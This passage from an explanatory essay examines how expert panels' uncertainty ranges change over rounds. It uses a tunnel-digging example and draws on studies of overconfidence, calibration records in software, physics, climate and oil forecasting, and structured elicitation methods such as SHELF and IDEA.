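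Groups with the shared alterations spent 22% of rounds clustered around a wrong temperature, compared with 10% for groups with separate alterations. People moved towards their companions' estimates almost exactly as much in both cases. The main difference was that shared errors looked like agreement instead of tending to cancel out, as separate errors did. Agents built on GPT, a language model, also did the task. They became less confident when the estimates were altered, but were less vulnerable to shared errors than the human groups.

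The experiment measured estimates rather than ranges, so it shows how a group can settle on a wrong midpoint but doesn't show how much too narrow its range becomes. The groups that saw unaltered estimates spent 16% of rounds clustered around a wrong value, which was not reliably different from the 22%. People also tend to undervalue several cards relative to one, which would offset some of the double counting. The arithmetic is certain, but how far a real panel falls short of the calculated effect depends on how many members ask where the reports came from.

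### An early view

A panel that has already formed an opinion may also look harder for faults in contrary evidence than in supporting evidence. Suppose it is 60% sure that the digging will take more than 40 months, then receives ten independent reports, five for and five against, each strong enough to change the odds by a factor of 1.5. The reports cancel out, so the panel should remain 60% sure. But if it finds faults in two of the contrary reports and discards them, it will become 77% sure. Even if those faults are real, the panel has made an error by not checking the supporting reports just as carefully.

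The correct rule gives the same answer whatever order independent signals arrive in. But Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pëllumb Reshidi in which the order affected people's final beliefs, one sign that early views matter.

Errors in first estimates also persisted in the temperature experiment. Before anyone saw another person's answer, the average estimate was 14 to 18 degrees too low, depending on the condition. In the last six rounds, it was still 9 to 12 degrees too low, despite the accurate thermometer. People whose first answers were especially low tended to keep giving low answers.

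This persistence may have another explanation. The true temperature could be anywhere from 50 to 250, with no unit given, and many of those values sound absurd for a room. Participants may have kept distrusting the thermometer for that reason, uninfluenced by their first answer. A panel may also have a good reason to stay near its first estimate, but it is more worrying if the range keeps narrowing around that estimate while contrary reports accumulate.

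### Confidence carried over

Even when people read new evidence fairly, they may carry their confidence in one belief over to another where it is less justified. Chan and colleagues asked participants how sure they were of their starting belief about the grid and, after the hint, of their updated belief. They measured overconfidence in each belief as the stated chance of being within three percentage points of the correct value, minus the share of answers that fell within that range.

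| Time viewing the grid | Overconfidence in the starting belief | Overconfidence in the updated belief |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a second | 37 points | 51 points |
| Up to 30 seconds | 3 points | 73 points |

People who had time to count the squares knew the starting figure well, and their confidence in it was about right. They kept most of that confidence after combining the figure with the hint, though most of them got that calculation wrong. The better they knew the starting figure, the more overconfident they became about the result and the less weight they gave the hint. A tunnel panel could make the same mistake if it knew the tunnel's length and the machine's record exactly, and felt just as confident in a forecast that depends on unknown rock.

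The size of the gap is partly due to the task. Coming within three points of a probability calculation is a strict test for students, and an expert who estimates months may never attempt that calculation. Everyone also did the quarter-second version first, so fatigue or habit could have contributed. Still, the experiment shows that sound confidence in one part of an estimate doesn't guarantee sound confidence in the whole.

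In a group, confidence may also come from a starting error that everyone shares. Salahshour and colleagues call this a shared anchor and measure it by how far the average of a group's four first estimates was from the truth. It predicted people's later errors more strongly than their own starting error. In the groups whose members saw separately altered estimates, people were also more confident when the shared anchor was larger and less confident when their personal error was larger. One interpretation is that people sense a problem when they alone are wrong but are reassured by agreement when the whole group is wrong.

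The link with confidence is tentative, because it appeared clearly in only one of the three conditions. The researchers also did not assign the anchors at random, so groups with large anchors may have differed in other ways. The link with later error is better supported. It matters for a panel of engineers who trained together and worked on the same previous tunnel, because their first ranges may agree before any discussion.

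### When irrelevant details reduce confidence

Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Yourself* that, despite these causes, people do not always grow surer when they receive more material. They told participants a story about thefts in a small town and asked which of two suspects was guilty. In each of ten rounds, there was a 45% chance of a clue against the guilty suspect, a 30% chance of a clue against the innocent one, and a 25% chance of a clue that concerned neither. Participants knew these probabilities, so they had good reason to ignore clues that concerned neither suspect.

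After an irrelevant clue, many people tended to move back towards 50%, even when earlier clues had given them good reason to suspect one man. On a scale from 0 to 1, their beliefs after such clues were off by 0.142 on average. The error was only 0.051 in a second group, which was told there was no new clue instead of being given an irrelevant one, and 0.103 in a third group, which did an equivalent task with coloured balls. The three groups had 379 people in total. The researchers classed 45% of those who saw irrelevant clues in the story as resetting their beliefs towards 50% after such a clue, compared with 11% of those who were told there was no new clue.

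Resetting delays decisions. In a simulation based on these results, someone who needed to be 90% sure before acting typically required 41 signals with irrelevant clues and 29 without them. At 95%, the figures were 78 and 45. Psychologists have known since 1981 about the *dilution effect*, in which irrelevant details can weaken the influence of relevant ones on a judgement. The new experiment shows that irrelevant details can also undo conclusions people have already reached.

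Weak evidence may therefore make people too sure only when they believe it is relevant, as the basketball fans believed the team names were. Plainly irrelevant material may leave them less sure than they should be. The card experiment cannot show where the boundary between these effects lies. In it, 69 of 72 people who saw a completely uninformative card correctly answered 50%, but they had started at 50%, so they would have given the same answer whether they ignored the card or reset their estimate.

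It is also unclear how the result applies to ranges. Unlike a choice between two suspects, an estimate in months has no obvious point of total uncertainty, so a panel might instead drift back to the wide range of its first round. Albertazzi and colleagues leave open why people reset. They may be trying to fit each detail into the story, or wondering why someone chose to mention it. Either way, a long report with a lot of background could cancel some of the narrowing that its useful pages justify. It could also hide double counting, because a panel that counts the same bores twice and then loses confidence over irrelevant details may end up with a range of about the right width.

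### Signs in a series of ranges

To look for these errors, a reader needs the ranges from every round and an evidence log, a dated list of what the panel learned between rounds, with the source and quality of each item. The signs below follow from how each cause works, and no study has tested them as a set. Correct updating can also produce some of them, so each sign is a reason to ask the panel about it rather than proof of a mistake.

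| Cause | Sign in the ranges and the log |
|---|---|
| Responding to striking evidence more than reliable evidence | The range narrows sharply after a small, dramatic survey but hardly changes after a large, undramatic one |
| Over-inferring from weak signals | The midpoint swings back and forth while the log shows only minor news |
| Counting overlapping sources as independent | The range narrows with each new report, but the log traces the reports to the same data |
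| Reading evidence through an early view | The range narrows around the first midpoint, and the log rates contrary reports as poorer than supporting ones |
| Carrying over confidence from the starting belief | The range stays narrow and the midpoint barely moves after a good survey that disagrees with it |
| Sharing an anchor | Members' first ranges nearly coincide, but an outside estimate falls well to one side |
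| Reacting to irrelevant details | The range widens after a report that has no bearing on the digging time |

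## What happened to real estimates as projects and research went on

Few organisations publish the ranges they state in each round, so there are few records in which to look for these signs. Those that exist come from software, physics, climate science and the oil industry. Some ranges narrowed for good reason, while others narrowed around a wrong value, stayed as wide as before, or widened for good reason.

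A range can shrink while the error stays the same. Suppose a panel first estimates that the tunnel will take 20 to 60 months, and it eventually takes 60. If the panel narrows its range to 34 to 46 months, the width falls from 40 months to 12, but the midpoint is still 40, so the error is still 20 months. If it instead moves the range to 35 to 75 months, the width stays the same, but the midpoint rises to 55 and the error falls to 5 months. The software records below contain single estimates, so they show errors but no ranges. Climate experts state ranges for the year 2100, so nobody can calculate their errors yet. The physics and oil records show both ranges and errors.

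### The cone of uncertainty

Many software managers expect estimates to improve as shown in the *cone of uncertainty*, a diagram of how far wrong an estimate can be at each stage of a project. At the first idea, a skilled estimator may be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, which for a 40-month tunnel would mean anything from 10 to 160 months. The range then narrows as the project advances. McConnell (2010), in *Software Development's Cone of Uncertainty*, places much of the narrowing in the first 20 to 30% of the project's calendar time.

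The cone began as the opinion of one expert, Barry Boehm, who published it in 1981 in *Software Engineering Economics*. In a footnote quoted in Laurent Bossavit's chapter *The Cone of Uncertainty*, Boehm wrote that the ranges "have been determined subjectively" and represent 80% limits. In 1990 Luiz Laranjeira described the same ranges as empirically validated, citing only Boehm's book. McConnell's 1996 book, which made the cone famous, then cited Laranjeira's paper as research. Bossavit had also taught the cone to engineers before checking where it came from. Through these citations, one person's 80% ranges came to look like several independent findings.

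McConnell's explanation of why the cone narrows is more useful than the cone's exact shape. Another week spent on an estimate would not make it more certain, McConnell says, because the uncertainty comes from the project itself. The range narrows only when people make decisions that rule out possible outcomes, such as what the product will not do. It widens again if they reverse those decisions. If they never make them, the range stays wide until the end, and McConnell calls it a cloud instead of a cone.

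This fits software better than tunnels, because much of the doubt about software concerns what people will choose to build. Choosing the tunnel's route and boring machine would narrow the panel's range, but drilling would also narrow it without anyone making a decision. Bossavit objects that the cloud leaves the model with no predictive power, since the model now allows for both estimates that converge and estimates that don't.

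In *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, Little (2006) tested the idea with records from Landmark Graphics, a software company in Houston. The range of uncertainty in the projects' schedules was nearly the same from beginning to end. This conflicts with the usual reading of the cone, but how worrying such a result is depends on whether the range is measured as a ratio or in months. Suppose the time left on the tunnel is always uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way. With 40 months left, the range is 27 to 60 months, and with 6 months left it is 4 to 9. The panel's range has shrunk from 33 months to 5 because less work remains, even though the panel has become no better at predicting the work ahead.

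A later reanalysis, The Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project*, shows how easily a cone can appear without any learning. It uses 882 estimates from 121 completed Landmark projects, about seven per project, and compares each project's actual length with its estimated length. An estimate of the total can't be shorter than the time already spent. When a fraction *p* of the actual time has passed, therefore:

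actual length / estimated length ≤ 1/*p*.

An estimate of a project's total length can't be shorter than the time already spent, so one edge of the cone has to close, whatever the managers know. A quarter of the way through, the project can take at most four times as long as its current estimate. The limit falls to twice as long at the halfway point and 1.25 times at 80%. If a panel announced every month, from month 12 of a 60-month dig, that the tunnel would be finished the next month, it would be wrong 47 times in a row, but its error would shrink steadily from 47 months to one.

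Nothing forces the other end of the range to move in, and managers have reasons to leave an estimate alone. The Shape of Code points out that managers who are behind schedule may delay saying so, while those with time to spare may hold it in reserve. At Landmark, managers reported every week but changed an estimate only when the core team agreed. The records therefore show what teams were willing to report, which may differ from what they believed. Both analyses use projects from the same company, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

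### Physical constants

Physics offers a better test because physicists publish measurements with error bars, which give a range for the true value. Later measurements are often so much more precise that researchers can treat them as the truth and count how many of the earlier ranges contained it. Henrion and Fischhoff did this for several sets of measurements in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986).

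The economist Robin Hanson summarises their results on the blog Overcoming Bias. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside their 98% ranges, which is about 21 misses instead of the expected 6. In seven smaller sets, the share of misses ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. These sets held only 14 to 40 estimates each. One miss in 14 is already 7%, so the lowest rates are weak evidence, but 57% is far too high to be chance.

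The speed of light is the best-known case of narrowing onto a wrong value. Physicists published recommended values with error bars meant to cover every source of doubt. According to the US Climate Change Science Program's draft report *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), for about 25 years early in the 20th century the recommended error bar did not contain today's value. The same happened with Planck's constant, Avogadro's number, and the charge and mass of the electron.

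These cases are less damning than they sound. The error bars for the speed of light covered one standard deviation, so even correct ones should miss the true value about a third of the time. Successive recommendations also drew on many of the same experiments, so the misses over those 25 years are more like one long miss than many separate ones. And physicists calculated some of the other constants from one another, so a mistake in one could affect others.

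The likely cause is systematic error, a fault that all of a laboratory's readings share. Laboratories often estimate their error from how much repeated readings vary, but this method misses shared faults, as it did with the ten consultants' reports. Youden reports in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the stated errors.

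Readers of Hanson's post disagreed about whether physicists should state wider ranges. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls this choice the dilemma of safety versus precision. Perry Metzger argued that no calculation can give the size of an unknown systematic error, and that widening every range by instinct would throw away information. Hanson replied that difficulty excuses error but not bias, because physicists can see their record and correct for it. Another reader suspected that journals prefer surprising results, which would make published ranges look too narrow even if physicists had calculated them correctly. Hanson answered that nearly all studies in this part of physics get published.

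A much larger analysis suggests that researchers estimate typical errors well but underestimate how often large ones occur. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. The stated errors were about right for typical differences between measurements, but differences of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as common as they would be under a normal distribution. The tunnel panel's calculations assume a normal distribution, so its 80% range could be sound while a 99% range built on the same assumption would miss far more than 1% of the time.

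Much of the narrowing in physics was justified, since measurements became more accurate and 93% of the particle estimates fell inside their 98% ranges. Estimates became overconfident when their stated errors shrank faster than their actual errors. Shlyakhter (1994) found similar overconfidence in national population projections and US energy projections, and proposed using the record of past errors to allow for problems nobody suspects.

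### Research that led away from the truth

In physics, estimates usually moved towards the right answer even when the error bars were too narrow. But sometimes new technical information leads scientists to beliefs that diverge over time from what turns out to be the right answer. In 2008 the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and two colleagues named this *negative learning*.

One of their cases was the ozone layer. In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In the early 1980s, improved models predicted smaller losses. But in 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey found a giant hole in the layer over the South Pole, as Popular Science's *Study Finds Ozone Hole Repair Contributes To Global Warming, Sea Ice Melt* (2009) recounts. The models had left out chemical reactions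 on the surfaces of particles in polar clouds, and refining the chemistry they did include could not have revealed the omission.

The case is only a partial match for a narrowing range, because the models mainly predicted gradual losses across the world, while the hole was a severe seasonal loss in one region. It is still a warning for the tunnel panel. If the panel's model of the hill leaves out underground water, each new survey of the rock may narrow the range around the wrong number of months.

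Oppenheimer and his colleagues also cited the West Antarctic ice sheet. Scientists warned in the 1970s that it might collapse. Later models made it look more stable, but observations then renewed the concern. Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, note that Greenland and West Antarctica have lost ice at an increasing rate since continental-scale observations began in 1992. Nobody yet knows how much ice West Antarctica will lose, so calling this negative learning assumes that the later, more pessimistic view is closer to the truth.

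### Ice-sheet ranges that widened

Models of the ice sheets were unreliable, so researchers asked experts for ranges. This produced one of the few published series of expert judgements on a single subject. Bamber and Aspinall surveyed ice-sheet specialists in 2010 and again in 2012. A partly different team held two workshops in 2018 and published the results in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019). Both studies tested the experts on questions with known answers and gave more weight to those who stated their uncertainty well. The table shows the experts' estimates of how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100.

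| Experts asked | Warming by 2100 | Middle estimate | 90% range | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 3.5°C, the experts' own forecast | 29 cm | 10 to 84 cm | 74 cm |
| 2018 | 2°C | 26 cm | 3 to 81 cm | 78 cm |
| 2018 | 5°C | 51 cm | 7 to 178 cm | 171 cm |

The 2018 range for 2°C is slightly wider than the 2012 range for 3.5°C, even though more warming should bring more uncertainty. If the width grows steadily with temperature, the 2018 range for 3.5°C would be about 125 cm wide, compared with 74 cm in 2012. The 2018 questions also fixed the temperature, which should have made the range narrower, because the 2012 range included the experts' uncertainty about how much the world would warm.

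Even so, Bamber and colleagues warn that the two studies are not directly comparable, because the questions and temperatures changed. Most details of the method changed too. The researchers assumed how the ice sheets' behaviour was related in 2012 but asked the experts in 2018, and including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. The final ranges combined the judgements of only eight of the 22 experts, those whose stated uncertainty passed the test. Researchers also disagreed about how to combine experts' judgements. In their commentary on *How to interpret expert judgment assessments*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) defended the earlier study against two researchers who had proposed another way of pooling its ranges.

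The 2010 and 2012 surveys allow a cleaner comparison, because 13 of the 14 original experts answered the same questions both times, without looking back at their first answers. The upper limit for West Antarctica's contribution to sea level rise in 2100 went from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year, but the central value hardly changed. Bamber and Aspinall took this as a sign that more experts thought the ice sheet could become unstable this century. A tunnel panel that learned of a possible underground river might likewise keep its best estimate and raise only its upper limit.

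By 2018 the experts had more such possibilities to consider. Bamber and colleagues attribute the wider ranges mainly to research that had refined understanding of how ice sheets behave and added new processes to the models. In one of these processes, tall ice cliffs at the sea's edge collapse under their own weight and expose more cliffs behind them. Continued ice loss may also have widened the ranges. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms* lists published projections of Antarctica's contribution to sea level by 2100 that show how much one new process can matter. Studies from 2013 to 2015 gave 90% ranges with upper ends between 13 and 33 cm. A 2016 model that included collapsing cliffs gave 15 to 113 cm in one version, and that range covered only one standard deviation either side of the mean.

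Between 2012 and 2018, the experts grew more confident about why Greenland was losing ice, even as their range for its future contribution to sea level widened. In 2012, they were undecided about whether the recent loss of ice from Greenland and West Antarctica was a long-term trend or a natural fluctuation. In 2018, 18 of the 22 attributed Greenland's accelerating loss largely or entirely to outside causes such as a warming climate, though they remained divided over West Antarctica. A reader who saw only the range would conclude that the experts knew less, but an evidence log would include both changes.

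Bamber and colleagues also call the widening "negative learning", but they mean that uncertainty grew, while the 2008 definition concerns movement away from the truth. A wider range may well be closer to the truth if the old one left out something real. It is unsettled whether the ice cliffs are such a case. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* notes that the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, reported well-understood and poorly understood processes separately. The well-understood processes alone gave an Antarctic contribution of 3 to 31 cm in a high-emissions scenario. Including the poorly understood ones, in a scenario with still higher emissions, gave an upper end of 56 cm. If later research rules out the collapse of ice cliffs, the experts will have good reason to narrow their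 ranges again.

### Oil forecasts with known outcomes

Oil production forecasts in Norway can be checked within a few years, whereas the ice-sheet experts' estimates can't be checked until 2100. When a company decides to develop a field, it must send the government a forecast of how much oil the field will produce, with low and high values that form an 80% range. Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues (2020), in *Production Forecasting*, compared such forecasts with actual production for fields approved from 1995 to 2017. For 32 fields, they could compare total production over the first four years with the forecast range.

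| Actual production | If the ranges were well calibrated | Norwegian fields |
|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 10% | 59% |
| Inside the 80% range | 80% | 31% |
| Above the high value | 10% | 10% |
| Below the middle forecast | 50% | 84% |

The share of fields above the high value was exactly right, but too many fell below the low value, so the ranges were too high as well as too narrow. Widening them equally in both directions would have included more of the disappointing fields but left the forecasts too optimistic.

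The 31% may exaggerate how narrow the companies' ranges were. The companies gave a range for each year, and the researchers built the four-year ranges by adding up the yearly variances. That is correct only if the errors in different years are independent, and a field that disappoints in its first year will probably disappoint in its second. If the yearly errors were perfectly correlated, the four-year range should be about twice as wide. This problem should grow as more years are added, but the results were much the same for totals of two to seven years. It also doesn't affect the finding that 84% of fields fell below the middle forecast.

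Other choices could push the result either way. Early government guidelines did not say what probabilities the low and high values stood for, and the researchers assumed an 80% range throughout. They also had to leave out forecasts whose low and high values were missing or equal to the average. Excluding the forecasts with no spread probably made the record look better, because they were as overprecise as a forecast can be.

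The companies' forecasts did not improve over the 22 years. Fields approved around 1996 fell far short of their forecasts, those approved around 2008 came close, and those approved around 2017 fell as far short as the first group. The hit rate stayed below 80% throughout. Meanwhile, the number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew by more than 600%. Bratvold and colleagues note that weather forecasters did much better over the same period, when seven-day forecasts became as accurate as five-day forecasts had been. They complain that the oil industry developed new ways to make forecasts without working as hard to check them.

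The researchers suspect that some companies inflated their forecasts to get projects approved. Forecasts were more optimistic when oil prices were low, which is when a field needs a higher forecast to look profitable. However, *Field features do not explain greenfield production forecasting bias*, a follow-up study of 71 Norwegian fields, considered oil prices, field size and reservoir complexity, and found that they did not explain the bias. Honest optimism could also produce the bias if planners focus on the details of their own field and ignore how similar fields turned out.

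These records contain one forecast per field, made when the company decided to invest. They show that an industry can keep stating poor ranges for two decades, even with known outcomes to learn from. Testing whether any one team narrowed its range too quickly between rounds requires a series of ranges for the same quantity, which these records do not include.

### What the records leave out

The Landmark records contain only completed projects, and cancelled ones may well have had the worst estimates. Suppose cities begin 100 tunnels, of which 50 would finish within their panels' 80% ranges and 50 would finish later. If the cities abandon 20 of the late ones, the recorded hit rate will be 50 out of 80, or about 63%, when it would have been 50% for all 100 tunnels.

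Projects that never began are missing too, which can make forecasters look worse than they are. A company choosing among many oil fields will tend to approve those with the highest forecasts. Some of those forecasts will be high because of errors, so the approved fields will disappoint on average even if the company's forecasts as a whole are unbiased. The Norwegian study includes only approved fields, so some of the apparent optimism may come from this selection.

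Later events can also hide a forecast's errors. From the sixth year on, the Norwegian fields produced more on average than the companies had forecast, and after 20 years total production was close to the forecast total. But Bratvold and colleagues found that most of the fields that reached their expected total had needed investment that the original forecasts did not include, such as new wells. If the city bought a second boring machine halfway through the dig, a forecast of 60 months could likewise turn out right for a reason the panel had never considered.

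The researchers also removed delays before judging the forecasts, by counting from the year production actually began. This separates errors about the oil from errors about the schedule, but a company counting on the income suffered from both. About 69% of the fields started late, and the average delay was 202 days.

Writers retell the stories of the speed of light and the ozone hole because the experts were wrong, and seldom mention the many quantities whose estimates settled without such errors. The 306 particle estimates are therefore a better guide to how often ranges fail than any single famous mistake. Hindsight makes missing pieces look obvious. After 1985, anyone could see that the ozone models needed the reactions in polar clouds, but a fair judgement of a range stated in 1984 depends on what experts could have known that year.

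## How to ask for the same range again

A tunnel panel can keep its ranges comparable by following the same steps in every round, whereas the ice-sheet researchers changed their questions and method between surveys. The steps below combine parts of several published procedures designed mainly to produce a single estimate.

1. The organiser fixes the definition, unit and date of the quantity. For the tunnel, it might be the number of months from the machine's first day of boring to its breakthrough, counting stoppages and assuming a start on 1 June 2028.
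2. Every member receives the same summary of the evidence.
3. Each member answers alone and in writing.
4. Each member gives a lower and an upper limit before a best estimate.
5. Each member imagines that the true value has turned out to lie just outside those limits, writes down what could have caused this, and widens the range if the cause is plausible.
6. The panel discusses why its answers differ.
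7. Each member revises their answer in private.

A vague definition can make members seem to disagree about the rock. If one member counts the weeks spent on repairs and another leaves them out, their ranges will differ even if they expect the same dig. The experts in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* had to agree on an exact definition before estimating. They then estimated the percentage change in the rate of illness, which the analysts combined with the existing rate and a population forecast to get the number of illnesses. A panel could likewise estimate how many metres the machine will bore each month, since it already knows the tunnel's length. If the definition has to change later, members can answer both the old and the new version for one round, so that later ranges can still be compared with earlier ones.

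O'Hagan used the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which experts read a draft evidence summary and add anything missing. Without a summary, they tend to rely on whatever comes to mind easily, such as recent results and their own work. By the panel's fourth round, the latest survey will be freshest in everyone's mind, so the summary needs to keep the earlier ones too.

SHELF includes a version of step 5. The facilitator asks each expert to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside their limits. An expert who would assume the report was mistaken can keep the limits, and one who would find it believable should widen them. Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, tested a cruder prompt on 31 students estimating the number of circles on a screen. After the students gave a range, the computer showed them values outside it and let them revise. Their final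 ranges contained the true number no more often than ranges given in answer to a simple question. The students did not have to think of a cause, so step 5 may work better, but this result is a reason not to rely on it.

### The four-step question

Members still have to say how sure they are of their limits. In the *four-step question*, each member gives the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value and a best estimate, then the chance that the truth lies between the two limits. In the older three-step question, the organiser sets the confidence level in advance, for example by asking for an 80% range.

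In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010), Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues studied 79 experts who estimated disease rates or populations of marine invertebrates. Across three studies, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, which is 12 percentage points too low but better than most earlier results. In the two studies that compared the formats, the four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations relative to the three-step one. The confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be large or almost nothing.

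Both formats ask for the limits first, so question order can't explain the advantage. It probably comes from letting people choose their own confidence level. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people were less overprecise when they assigned a confidence level to their own range than when they had to fit a range to a given confidence level.

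Mandel and colleagues tested the usual argument for asking for the limits first, which is that people otherwise stay too close to their best estimate. In three experiments, 550 members of the public answered questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. Some gave their best estimate first and others gave it last. The order had no significant effect on how wide their ranges were, how confident they felt or how often the ranges were right. After conversion to 80%, the ranges contained the truth between 62% and 67% of the time with both orders combined. Best estimates were slightly more accurate when they came last, but only one of nine tests was significant.

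Experts may respond differently from people answering an online survey, and earlier studies of question order have found conflicting results. Asking for the limits first takes no extra effort, so a new panel may as well do it. A panel that has already completed several rounds in the other order would lose more by switching than it could expect to gain.

### Converting answers to a common level

Members who choose their own confidence levels will choose different ones, so the organiser must convert their ranges before comparing them. Mandel and colleagues use a linear rule from Hemming, Burgman and colleagues' *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*. If *B* is the best estimate, *L* and *U* are the limits, *C* is the stated confidence and *S* is the level wanted, then:

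new lower limit = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

new upper limit = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Suppose a member gives a range of 30 to 50 months, a best estimate of 40 and a confidence of 60%. The linear rule multiplies each half of the range by 80/60, which gives an 80% range of 26.7 to 53.3 months. The rule assumes that probability is spread evenly, so scaling to 100% would imply that the member is certain the answer lies between 23.3 and 56.7 months.

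A normal distribution has tails, so its range grows faster as confidence rises. The middle 60% lies within 0.842 standard deviations of the centre and the middle 80% within 1.282. Multiplying each half of a 60% range of 30 to 50 months by 1.282/0.842, or 1.52, gives an 80% range of 24.8 to 55.2 months. The table converts the same 30 to 50 range from different starting confidence levels.

| Stated confidence in 30 to 50 months | 80% range, linear rule | 80% range, normal rule |
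|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24.0 to 56.0 | 21.0 to 59.0 |
| 60% | 26.7 to 53.3 | 24.8 to 55.2 |
| 80% | 30.0 to 50.0 | 30.0 to 50.0 |
| 95% | 31.6 to 48.4 | 33.5 to 46.5 |

The choice of rule affects how much a member seems to have learned. If a member states 30 to 50 months in two rounds in a row but raises their confidence from 60% to 80%, the converted range narrows by 25% under the linear rule and by 34% under the normal rule. The organiser should therefore choose a rule before the first round and keep it. The normal rule is consistent with the variance calculations used for the tunnel so far.

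Neither rule corrects overprecision, and conversion can add its own errors. Mandel and colleagues describe a study by Budescu and Du in which people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges were too wide. Stretching a 50% range that is already too wide may produce an 80% range that the person would reject. It is safer to show members their converted ranges and let them make changes.

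The organiser should also check that the conversion changes the range in the right direction. *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia* (Hudson, Brookes and Ward, 2017) used the four-step question to estimate quantities including the number of illegal fishing boats that arrive each year. Its printed formula appears to have the ratio upside down. It would turn the 60% range of 30 to 50 months into an 80% range of 32.5 to 47.5, which is narrower when it should be wider.

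### Choosing between values instead of stating limits

Welsh and Begg's More-Or-Less method produces a range without asking the person for limits. A computer starts with a very wide range and repeatedly shows the person two values from it. The person picks the value they think is closer to the truth and says how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. If a panel member sees 30 and 70 months and is certain that 30 is closer, the computer rules out everything above 50, the halfway point. After ten pairs, the remaining values form the range, and the computer works out a best estimate from the less certain choices.

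In the experiment with circles, about 85% of these ranges contained the true number, compared with fewer than 30% of the ranges that the same students stated directly. But these ranges were 264 circles wide on average, while the directly stated ones averaged between 72 and 84. The computer started from a range of 0 to 400, and the true number was always between 100 and 300. Someone who ignored the screen and always answered 68 to 332 would have given ranges of the same width and been right every time.

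The best estimates are better evidence for the method. Their correlation with the true number was 0.64, while the midpoints or best guesses from the direct questions showed almost no relation to it. This improvement may have come partly from looking at each screen for longer. *Reducing overconfidence in forecasting with repeated judgement elicitation* reports that the method also helped with real forecasts 7 and 28 days ahead, cutting the gap between stated confidence and hit rate from more than 25 percentage points to 7.

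A panel could use the method to check whether its members have dismissed some values too early. But the method gives a range of every value a person has not ruled out, rather than an 80% range, so switching to it halfway through a series would make the panel look suddenly less certain.

### Discussion, revision and pooling

Most published procedures have experts answer privately before any discussion, as Forsyth, Uttley and colleagues (2025) note in *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*. The procedures differ mainly in what happens next. The table compares SHELF with two other widely used procedures, IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") and Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke.

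| | SHELF | IDEA | Cooke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of the estimates | Yes, led by a facilitator | Usually, led by a facilitator | No |
| Revision | The group agrees on new judgements | Each expert answers again in private | None |
| Pooling | The group agrees on one distribution | A formula averages the final answers, with equal or unequal weights | A formula gives more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers |

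In a SHELF session, the facilitator asks the experts what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so they do not have to share one opinion. O'Hagan reports that experts have always managed to agree on this. The facilitator also compares the group's final uncertainty with the spread of the private answers. If the group is surer than that spread suggests, and nothing in the discussion justifies it, the members may have made one another overconfident.

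In O'Hagan's own workshop, the group gave a 20% chance that the rate of illness would rise by more than 4%, although four of the five experts had privately put it at 25% or more. O'Hagan questioned the figure and the experts defended it, but nobody wrote down their reasons, so a later reader can't tell whether the change from their private estimates was justified.

Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, warn that seeking consensus can artificially narrow the final range. They also find little or no evidence for choosing one procedure over another. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, know of no large experiment that compares the three procedures. In several sets of IDEA data, discussion usually improved the group's judgement. In the first study to check SHELF's results against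 the truth, the group did better than any of its members had alone, but it had only three members.

IDEA is practical for repeated rounds because it collects a private range from each person after the discussion. A pooled range can hide what happened to the individual ones. Suppose one member states an 80% range of 20 to 40 months and another states 40 to 60. Averaging their probabilities with equal weight gives a pooled 80% range of about 23 to 57 months. If both members state 30 to 50 in the next round, the pooled range is also 30 to 50, which is about 40% narrower, although neither member has become surer. Averaging their limits would have given 30 to 50 both times and hidden the original disagreement. The organiser should keep the individual ranges and use the same pooling rule in every round.

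Discussion can also make people less sure. For *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, Singh, Sinner and colleagues (2017) interviewed specialists on two bays in New Zealand, then brought most of them together for a workshop. The specialists rated from 0 to 1 how badly threats such as pollution would affect fisheries, shellfish farming, recreation and biodiversity. The researchers compared 14 people's private answers from before and after the discussion. The ranges had widened by an average of 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the subject, while the best estimates had moved closer together.

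The researchers conclude that the workshop reduced overconfidence, but nobody knows the true values, so the new ranges could be too wide. There was also no comparison group, so the specialists may have grown more cautious just because they had more time to think. The definitions changed too, as some people first rated the effects of farming and later rated the mud that washes off farmland, which the researchers treated as the same threat. The specialists also chose their own confidence levels, and the paper doesn't describe converting them to a common level, so some ranges may be wider only because the specialists chose a higher confidence level.

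If discussion does widen ranges, the tunnel panel must compare private answers only with private answers from other rounds, and revised answers only with revised ones. Otherwise, the change between rounds would mix the effect of discussion with the effect of new evidence.

### Whether to show people their previous range

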